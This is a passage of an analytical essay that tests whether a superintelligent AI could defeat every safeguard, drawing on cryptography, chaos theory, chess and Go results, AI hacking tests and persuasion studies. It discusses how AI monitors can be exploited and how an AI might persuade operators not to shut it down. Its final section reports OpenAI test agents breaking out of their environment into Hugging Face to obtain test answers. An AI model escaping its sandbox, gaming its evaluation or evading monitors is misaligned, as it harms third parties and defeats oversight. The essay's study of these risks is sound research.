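The CSER proposal fits today's AI badly, because developers train large models instead of writing them line by line, and AI agents routinely write and run new programs. The proposal is about what developers could build, and its approach is much like that of the formally verified systems Aguirre has in mind. Harm is also harder to define in practice than in the proof, where it is a labelled routine that a checker could search for. For example, a sentence that is sound advice for one reader can be fatal for another.

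In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can identify every computer virus without error. His argument resembles the one about Contrary, since a program could run the detector on itself and spread only if the detector classified it as harmless. Virus scanners are still useful because they detect known viruses and common kinds of suspicious behaviour, and users can tolerate some mistakes. But their makers often learn about a new virus only after it has infected somebody, which might be too late with a superintelligence.

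Strictly speaking, the halting theorem doesn't apply to any real computer, because Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory. A computer with $n$ bits of memory and no further input has at most $2^n$ different states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat forever. An observer could therefore always find out whether it halts by waiting long enough. But even one kilobyte of memory, or 8,000 bits, allows about $10^{2408}$ states. In practice, the obstacle is the time and computing power needed, which vary enormously from one program to another.

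The theorem limits AIs as well as people. A superintelligence can't have a general method for finding the flaw in every possible piece of security software, because no general method can work out what every possible program does. This is only partly reassuring, for the reason the CSER researchers gave. The AI would need to understand only the particular safeguards it faced.

### A lock that no intelligence could open

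The one-time pad is a more direct challenge to the strong version. This cipher remains secure no matter how clever the eavesdropper is or how fast its computers are.

Suppose a company's board wants to send an operator the four-bit message 1011. The two sides already share a secret key of four random bits, 0110, which they made by tossing a coin four times. The board compares the message with the key, position by position, and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ:

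$$1011 \oplus 0110 = 1101.$$

The operator does the same with 1101 and the key, and gets 1011 back. An AI that intercepts 1101 can try every possible key. Here are five of the sixteen:

| Key tried | Message it gives |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 1101 |
| 0010 | 1111 |
| 0110 | 1011 |
| 1000 | 0101 |
| 1101 | 0000 |

The other eleven keys give the other eleven messages. Every possible message appears exactly once, and nothing marks the right one.

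The AI may have had reasons to expect a particular message. If it gave 1011 a 70 percent chance before the interception, it should give it exactly 70 percent afterwards. Whatever message $m$ the board chose, there was a 1 in 16 chance that the coin tosses would turn it into 1101, so

$$P(m \mid 1101) = \frac{P(m) \times \frac{1}{16}}{\frac{1}{16}} = P(m).$$

Extra intelligence does not help because the intercepted bits contain no information about the message except its length. The strong version is false if it means that a superintelligence could overcome any obstacle people could devise.

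The same idea can protect a machine as well as a message. Suppose a machine starts only when someone enters a random 128-bit code and locks permanently after three wrong attempts. Without the code, nobody can do better than guess, and the chance of guessing correctly is $3/2^{128}$, or about $10^{-38}$.

The one-time pad keeps a message secret, but it doesn't stop anyone from changing it. A dishonest courier who can't read the message can still flip the last bit of 1101, so that the operator receives 1100 and decodes it as 1010. Cryptographers therefore add a check value, computed with more secret random bits, so that the operator will almost certainly detect any change.

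### Locks that rest on unproved mathematics

Few people use one-time pads, because the key has to be as long as everything they will ever send, and both sides need a copy beforehand. The internet relies mostly on ciphers with short keys, which people trust because nobody has found a practical way to break them.

RSA is one of the best known. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but anyone who starts from 3,233 has to search for the factors. Trying the primes in order, they would reach 53 on the sixteenth attempt. For a 1,024-bit number, which has about 309 digits, trying primes in order would take far longer than the age of the universe. Mathematicians know much better methods, but these still take a lot of computation for numbers of that size, and nobody has proved that a quick method doesn't exist.

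The question is related to P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Factoring is quick to check, because you only have to multiply. If P equals NP, a fast way to factor exists, at least in the mathematicians' sense of fast. But factoring might be easy even if P doesn't equal NP, so proving P ≠ NP wouldn't show that RSA is safe. In November 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, known as VP ≠ VNP, which had been open for 47 years. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), the second proof appeared less than four hours after the first, and P versus NP remained open.

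People have already used AI to weaken RSA. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics chips, and factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days. The job would have taken a single chip about 30 years, so roughly 1,100 must have been running at once. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents worked with cryptographers to find ways to forge signatures and factor keys with fewer resources. Security experts already advised against keys that short, and Kovacs reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

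An attacker can sometimes defeat a safeguard without solving the mathematical problem it relies on. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) covered a method that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. So even if someone proved that factoring is hard, that wouldn't prove that RSA signatures are secure.

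A more serious disclosure followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies made their discoveries separately and didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had been there all along. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat. American agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

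Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. Cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers, using different mathematics that lacks these weaknesses. But its security is also unproved, and AI has begun to test it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no system in use was affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Anthropic's unreleased models had since found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical.

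These discoveries support the weak version of the prediction. People had relied on widely used cryptography partly because experts had failed to break it, but AI models that aren't even superintelligent found flaws that the experts had missed.

The discoveries also show defenders using AI to find weaknesses in time to fix them, as Buterin hoped. That worked because researchers ran the tests and reported the results, whereas an AI working against people would have concealed them. But the strong version of the claim, that a superintelligent AI could defeat every safeguard, requires every such cryptographic system to have a flaw, and if no fast way to factor large numbers exists, no intelligence will find one.

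### The people around a perfect lock

Someone who holds the strong version could accept everything about the one-time pad and reply that a superintelligence would bypass it. The board's message exists in readable form before anyone encodes it and after the operator decodes it. Whoever makes, carries, stores or destroys the key might be careless or open to persuasion. If the board gets its random bits from a chip instead of a coin, the chip's designer may know what bits it will produce.

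Ordinary mistakes can be enough. Suppose the board uses the key 0110 again to send the message 0001, which becomes 0111. An eavesdropper who has both encoded messages can compare them:

$$1101 \oplus 0111 = 1010 = 1011 \oplus 0001.$$

The key has cancelled out, so the eavesdropper knows exactly where the two messages differ. Anyone who guesses one message can work out the other. In the 1940s, American codebreakers read parts of some Soviet messages because the makers of the pads had issued some pages twice.

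This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. The original claim was that superior intelligence can overcome any obstacle, and the new one is that every arrangement people build will contain a weak point the AI can reach. No theorem establishes the new claim. Whether an arrangement has such a weak point depends on choices such as how many people hold the key, who makes the equipment and whether the AI can talk to any of them.

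People can measure how much they let a confined AI communicate. Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned Yampolskiy's suggestion that such an AI should answer only yes or no. With 20 answers, it could convey at most one of $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible messages, provided that nothing else about the answers, such as their timing, carried information. That is too few for it to dictate the design of a weapon, but a single answer could still cause harm if people asked the AI whether to fire a weapon they already had.

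### How far ahead anyone can see

To anticipate what people will do about a threat, an AI has to predict their behaviour and the events that influence it. Chaos theory limits how far ahead it could do so. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If $\delta$ is the error in the first measurement and $\lambda$ is the rate of growth, the error after time $t$ is $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size $\Delta$, which happens after about

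$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

The logarithm is bad news for the forecaster. Suppose errors double every two days, so that $\lambda = (\ln 2)/2$ per day. Measurements 1,000 times finer then extend the forecast by

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\lambda} = 2\log_2 1000 \approx 20 \text{ days}.$$

Another thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by another 20 days. Forecasting a year further ahead would require measurements about $10^{55}$ times finer. In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so better measurements would help even less.

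Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson used this kind of argument in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. They noted that weather simulations predicting more than about ten days ahead do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. In a companion piece, Heninger (2023) calculated how quickly a pinball becomes unpredictable. Uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round obstacle, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the obstacle after 12 bounces. A superintelligence watching the pinball table would face the same limit, because its measurements don't contain the information it needs.

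AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which a superintelligent AI causes a disaster by planning a long chain of events, starting with a remark that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in the next conversation. At some point such a chain would pass through something chaotic, so no intelligence could plan it. AI Impacts, the research group that published all three pieces, conceded that few people's worries depend on stories like this.

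Human brains may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts put the typical timescale for chaos in neurons at less than a second. In whatever respects a brain is chaotic, even the best possible copy would soon stop behaving like the original. An AI therefore couldn't rehearse a conversation with a simulated operator and count on the real one to react the same way. But people are often predictable in the ways that matter. You can be fairly sure that an employee will come to work next Tuesday, even though nobody can foresee what she will say at lunch. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that plenty of ordinary people already manipulate others very well without simulating them.

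People can also make themselves unpredictable. Suppose an inspector rolls a ten-sided die each morning to decide which of ten laboratories to visit. The inspector can publish this method without revealing the day's choice, and an AI in one of the laboratories faces a 10 percent chance of a visit each day, however intelligent it is. Premise 3, that the AI can learn or infer what the safeguards are, then holds for the method but not for the day's choice. The AI could stay ready for a visit every day, but that would limit what it can do, which would be a partial success for the inspector.

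### Steering instead of forecasting

The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos made it impossible for a superintelligence to carry out plans, people couldn't carry them out either. People manage by finding regularities and by changing the situation so that the chaos matters less. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made the same point about pinball. Experts keep the ball in parts of the table where they can control it, so they seldom need to predict a long series of bounces.

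The arithmetic shows how much easier steering can be. Suppose again that errors double every two days, and that an AI has to keep some error below 10 units for 20 days. If it acts once and then waits, the error will double ten times, so it has to start below

$$\frac{10}{2^{10}} \approx 0.01 \text{ units}.$$

If the AI can correct its course every day, the error grows by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$ between corrections. It then needs to get within only about 7 units each time, which is about 700 times less precise than it would have to be without daily corrections.

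AI Impacts accepts much of this. Its researchers noted that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, though they would have to adjust their methods daily as new uncertainties grew. Barak and Edelman had argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, citing Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggested that extra intelligence might bring smaller gains in the politicians' and executives' jobs, where other qualities such as charisma also count. The group doubted Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people using narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

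Steering depends on continued access, a weakness that forecasting lacks. In the example, an AI that misses two daily corrections in a row will drift outside the limit. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that if an AI has to keep intervening to guide somebody, a retreat in the countryside might clear that person's mind of its influence. Such a break would be much harder to arrange for a government that consulted the AI every hour.

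## What contests between unequal opponents show

Some obstacles would stop any intelligence, but most safeguards aren't of that kind. Whether those safeguards would hold depends on how much greater ability helps against an opponent with more resources. Contests between unequal opponents provide some measurements of this, which bear mostly on premise 4, that the AI could find a counter to each safeguard. The best measurements come from chess. Those from hacking and persuasion are rougher but more relevant.

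### What a rating gap means

Chess organisations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A player's rating rises after good results and falls after bad ones. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two equal players each expect 50 percent. A gap of 400 points gives

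$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-1}} = \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 91\%,$$

and a gap of 800 points gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-2}} = \frac{1}{1.01} \approx 99\%.$$

Under the Elo rating system, every extra 400 points in the gap between two players multiplies the ratio of their expected scores by ten. The weaker player's expected share soon becomes tiny but never reaches zero.

Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a 44-game match between Tang, a grandmaster, and an early version of Leela, a free chess program that learned by playing against itself. Tang scored 4 points, from one win and six draws, to Leela's 40. Under the formula, that ten-to-one ratio corresponds to a gap of exactly 400 rating points. People guarding an AI might be satisfied with a draw, since they only have to stop it from getting through. By that standard, Tang held out in 7 of the 44 games, or 16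 percent.

The rating formula can't predict how a superintelligence would do against human safeguards, because ratings are calculated from past results and there are none for that contest. Ratings also don't carry over from one game to another.

### Playing without a rook

Both sides start an ordinary game of chess with the same pieces, but Hoel's argument that a superintelligence can lose from a bad enough position concerns cases where the weaker player starts with far more. Chess players traditionally arrange this by giving odds, which means the stronger player removes one of their own pieces before the game. Leela's developers have built special versions of the chess program for such games. They estimate that if losing a particular pawn counts as 1, losing a knight counts as about 3, a rook about 4 and the queen about 8.

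In March 2024, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the grandmaster David Navara easily beat a version of the chess engine Leela that started without a knight. Nine months later, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, lost to a new version with the same handicap. Navara's score corresponds to a lead of about 147 rating points and Liang's to a deficit of about 130, so Leela had gained roughly 280 points, although this estimate is rough because the two matches had only 24 games between them. Most of the improvement came from a neural network trained specifically for handicap games. A position that would otherwise be hopeless may become playable with practice.

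Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, has played the chess program Leela at three handicaps. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the handicap programs, reported that Nakamura drew the match in which Leela had no queen, but lost when it was missing only a rook or a knight. Kaufman wrote that Nakamura was surprised to lose at rook odds.

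The games are much harder for Leela when people have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event where strong club players and masters had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played up to 12 opponents at once and moved at blitz speed, meaning a few minutes for a whole game. The most recent result, from March 2026, is in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The project offered $300 to the first titled player to get a winning score in blitz against a version that gave up its queen in exchange for one knight.

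| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Pace | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight (March 2024) | David Navara | Fast | 3 out of 10 |
| Knight (December 2024) | Awonder Liang | Fast | 9½ out of 14 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14 out of 16 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9½ out of 14 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly blitz | 44½ out of 59 |
| Rook | Jerusalem players | Slow | 22 out of 31 |
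| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14 out of 34 |

The two rook-odds rows for groups of players show similar results, although the grandmasters had an average rating of 2714 and the Jerusalem players 2166. Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games against the grandmasters and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Extra time was therefore worth nearly 600 points to the human side, enough by Elo's formula to turn an even match into a 97 percent score. The real figure may be somewhat smaller, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and with one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight.

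Joel Benjamin's slow match against Leela in January 2025, in which Leela played without a knight, also went better for the human. Kaufman wrote in a forum discussion that Benjamin led 4 to 3 with one game left, so he could do no worse than draw the match (quoted in Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

These results support Hoel's claim that resources can make up for a large difference in skill. The estimate that a grandmaster should beat AlphaZero without its queen also looks about right, except in the fastest games. But people needed to use their advantage almost perfectly. In Jerusalem, nobody who played with less than 97 percent accuracy, as measured by the chess program Stockfish, beat Leela at rook odds, and some people lost with 90 to 92 percent. In the 2026 challenge, several grandmasters failed before Xiong succeeded, and Xiong had a losing record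 on his first day.

Extra time can help a weaker player, but people guarding an AI might not get it. A chess clock guarantees a player time to think, whatever the opponent does. People in a conflict with a much faster AI would have that guarantee only if they had built something that made the AI wait.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Elo's system assumes that one number can describe a player's strength, so a player who regularly beats a champion should beat most other people too. Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones, provides an exception. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

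The attacking program won by tricking KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well. It usually got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The same trick worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against a top program in early 2023.

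Attempts to repair the weakness had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the trap, put it through repeated rounds of attack and repair, and tried a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

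The attack on the Go program KataGo is good evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a weakness that a much less capable opponent can exploit. It doesn't show that people could beat a superintelligence in the same way. The attacking program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its losses, leave the game or notice that it was a target. Developers can practise on copies of their own AIs, but they may not know whether a copy behaves as the original would given a real chance to take over.

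The result may be worse news for people who hope to use AI as a safeguard. Buterin's proposal depends on loyal AI analysts, and other proposals have AIs monitoring one another. If a superhuman Go program can keep falling for versions of the same trick after its developers know about it, an AI monitor could have the same problem. An AI that could practise against a copy of the monitor could look for its weaknesses, as the attacking program did in Go. This supports the weak version of the prediction, because a safeguard that performs well on average may still fail against an opponent who is looking for its flaws.

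### Breaking into a guarded network

In computer security, people can test AI directly against safeguards that companies use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its hardest such test on 1 December 2026. Its simulated company network, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. A security firm helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their computers, helped review the design. Unlike an earlier test network, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

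Each model began with a connection to the network but no account on it, and received no help beyond the goal of gaining control of the systems used for research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gave median costs of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also faster, with a median of 15.4 hours against 42.6.

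Twelve successes in twelve runs doesn't mean that the model would always succeed. If its true success rate were 78 percent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect record, because

$$0.78^{12} \approx 0.05.$$

But even 78 percent would be a very poor result for the network's defences, particularly at $168 an attempt.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against helping with hacking. A setup mistake gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, which let them skip an early stage of the attack. The network also lacked one standard Windows protection, which didn't work well in the simulation, and its software was missing recent security updates. Most importantly, the network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to alarms. However, AISI thought that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could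 have improved the models' results.

The lack of a responder matters a great deal for premise 5, that the AI can act before people respond. Fifteen hours is long enough for a security team to notice an intruder and disconnect it if the intruder is noticeable, and there is some evidence that these models are. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, succeeding in every simulated network attack compared with 94 percent for Sol. But it was hardly better at evading detection, scoring 52 percent compared with Sol's 51. It also couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets.

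Results in these tests depend heavily on the network. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in Irregular's simulations but never got through Zero Energy. A score of 100 percent on either may only mean that the test has become too easy. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders, partly because models may soon beat every network that has none.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran 20 experiments in which one AI attacked a simulated network and another defended it. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and each session lasted about six hours. The attacker succeeded in all ten experiments on a business network. In the ten on a military network, the defender either won or reached a stalemate. The attacking model was always the same, and changing the defending model didn't alter this pattern. The network's design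 seems to have mattered more than which model defended it.

This would encourage people who want to protect themselves by arranging the starting position well. But the same research group had found earlier that an AI facing no defender took about 48 hours to take over a military network of this kind, and about 4 hours to take over a business one. Six hours might therefore have been too short even if nobody had defended the military network. Balassone and colleagues argued that more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and started repeating themselves, though a more capable attacker might not have run out. The company that led the study sells AI for cybersecurity, so an independent replication would be useful.

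### What good practice prevents

A week before AISI published its results, the NCSC gave a calmer account of real attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, but judged that good security practice could prevent nearly all of them. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The attackers' tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, but also noisy, which made them easy to detect. The NCSC warned that future tools might be quieter.

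The two findings are compatible because they concern different attackers and different defences. The real attackers mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, often against organisations that had neglected basic security. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices and faced two of the most capable models in the world with their safeguards off. Good practice can therefore defeat most of today's attackers but still fail against a stronger one if nobody is monitoring for attacks. By 1 December NCSC's tone had changed. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

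The NCSC's judgement also covers only attacks that somebody noticed. If noisy attacks are easier to detect, they will be overrepresented in what the agency sees. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the AI agents that got into real companies' systems over the summer also mostly used basic methods, such as exposed passwords. Those methods were enough against those companies, so their use doesn't show the most the agents could have done.

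Buterin expects defenders to benefit from AI at least as much as attackers do. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks this isn't true yet. He warned in September that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defences would struggle to keep pace. A defender who lets an AI reconfigure a hospital's network risks breaking something patients need, which an attacker can usually ignore. Chismon was describing the short term, so Buterin could still be right once people have had time to build and test automated defences.

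### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is the most important contest for safeguards that depend on people, because an AI that can talk an operator out of using an off switch doesn't have to disable it. Most experiments have tested whether AI can change people's opinions on politics or facts, which is easier to study than whether it can make a trained guard break a rule.

Schoenegger and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They gave 1,242 people an online quiz. Some participants chatted with a persuader, who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. About 68 percent of the time, participants chose the answer Claude argued for, compared with about 60 percent for human persuaders.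 Claude did better whether it was arguing for right or wrong answers.

An advantage of eight percentage points is real but not overwhelming. Both percentages include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not experienced negotiators or con artists. The AI's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on, possibly because people became more wary of it.

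In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without those details, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel combined seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) and found no significant overall difference between AI and people. So the models of that period were about as persuasive as ordinary people, and somewhat more persuasive under some conditions.

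Much larger experiments show what makes an AI persuasive, though they don't compare it with human persuaders. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Conversations with GPT-4o changed people's views about 40 percent more than reading a short message it had written. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained.

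Making the models larger helped only gradually. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. If that trend continued, a model trained with a million times as much computing power would gain only

$$6 \times 1.6 = 9.6 \text{ points}.$$

This counts against the idea that persuasion turns into mind control as AI gets more capable. But training models specifically to persuade raised the effect by as much as 51 percent, and instructing them how to argue raised it by up to 27 percent, so models can become more persuasive without getting larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Nobody can safely extend the trend to a superintelligence, which might find approaches that none of the 19 models used.

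Some beliefs are harder to shift than others. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to an AI about the 2024 presidential election. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposing voters by around 10 points. Most Americans already knew a lot about Trump and Harris, and few were likely to change sides after one conversation.

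AI persuasion can last longer on subjects other than politics. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's confidence in a conspiracy theory they believed by about 20 percent on average, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. The AI was arguing for something true and had good evidence, so the result doesn't show that an AI could implant a false belief as durably.

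None of these participants was guarding anything. They had little to lose by changing their minds, and nobody had warned them that the AI might be an enemy or told them to check with a colleague. An operator with firm instructions might be much harder to persuade. But an AI at work, unlike those in the experiments, could talk to the operator every day for a year, learn what worries them, and build a record of being right. It would also need to change only one decision, perhaps by persuading the operator to wait an hour before cutting the power, so an effect that fades within a month would be enough.

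All these experiments used models well behind the best now available, so they are useful for showing that AI can match people at persuasion but less useful for showing its limits. Research has also found that overseers succeed less often at checking an AI as its capability advantage over them grows.

### Rules, goals and repeated trials

The rules of chess don't let a program bribe the arbiter or let its opponent unplug it. In a conflict between people and a superintelligence, both sides would have more options, and it isn't obvious who would benefit more. An AI might attack something that nobody had thought of as part of the contest, as MIRI expects. People might shut down a whole data centre in response to an attack they didn't understand. Results from games with fixed rules can therefore understate or overstate the danger of a real conflict.

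The contests also had goals that everyone involved understood. Navara knew that Leela was trying to checkmate him, and the models attacking Zero Energy had a precisely defined target. People guarding a misaligned AI might not know what its goal was, or even that it was working against them. An AI that seems to be cooperating can collect resources that people would not willingly give to a known opponent. But a clear target also makes an attacker's work easier. An attacker can easily tell when it has gained control of a network, while disempowering humanity has many stages, and an AI would have trouble telling whether it had completed some of them.

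The largest difference between these contests and a conflict with a superintelligence may be that games can be repeated. An Elo rating is meaningful only because players meet many times, and Xiong could lose on his first day without losing the challenge. The program that beat KataGo could fail throughout its training without consequence. People could also test their own safeguards repeatedly, using an AI to attack them and making repairs after each attack, as long as that AI wasn't strong enough to do lasting harm. A conflict with a superintelligence that was strong enough might leave neither side a second attempt.

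## Whether there would be warning and time to act

A safeguard that depends on a person works only if the person acts in time. Premise 5 of the prediction, that an AI could act before people respond, is about a race between two durations. One is the warning period, the time between clear signs of danger and the point after which people could no longer act on them. The other is how long people take to notice the signs, agree on what they mean and do something about them. If $W$ is the warning period, people win the race when

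$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{agree}} + T_{\text{act}} < W.$$

Nobody can measure $W$ for a superintelligence that doesn't exist. But several failures at AI companies in 2026 provide evidence about the left-hand side, because in each one people had to notice a problem and decide what to do.

### Six weeks of signs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff later traced the attack's origins to 7 May. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their closed test environment in late May. This discovery led to no action, and The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* said that OpenAI's teams failed to raise the alarm.

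A monitoring tool produced another alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The main attack began on 8 July, as Fortune (2026) reported from OpenAI's own investigation. Staff therefore had 11 days from the alert, and about six weeks from the first sighting, to prevent the attack.

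So noticing wasn't the main problem. The delay came from people who had seen the signs and didn't conclude that they were serious.

That decision probably looked more reasonable in June than it does now. Suppose a company loses one day of work if it stops an evaluation and 500 days if it has a serious incident. Stopping is worthwhile only if more than one alert in 500 is genuine. If the incident might be irreversible, the loss is so much larger that one genuine alert in a million could justify stopping. But companies learn how to respond to alerts by living through incidents, so they may set their threshold for stopping to suit the incidents they can survive.

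Hugging Face's staff had much less time. The company recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, according to its technical timeline, or one every 22 seconds on average. At that rate, the attackers would have taken about 27 actions while a person stopped to think for ten minutes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the intrusion, which had spread over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

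AI also helped the company's staff reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but these refused to analyse the records because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then switched to an open model on their own computers. Buterin hoped that defenders would have powerful AI too, and here they did, but only because they could find a model that would analyse the records.

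Outsiders learned in stages what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had also discovered the activity internally.

The scale of the attack became clear only at the end of August, about six weeks after it ended. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, not one or two as previously believed (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). METR's investigators had spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July (beSpacific, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026),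 so the weeks when people could still have prevented the attack received less outside scrutiny than the attack itself.

### What outsiders learned later

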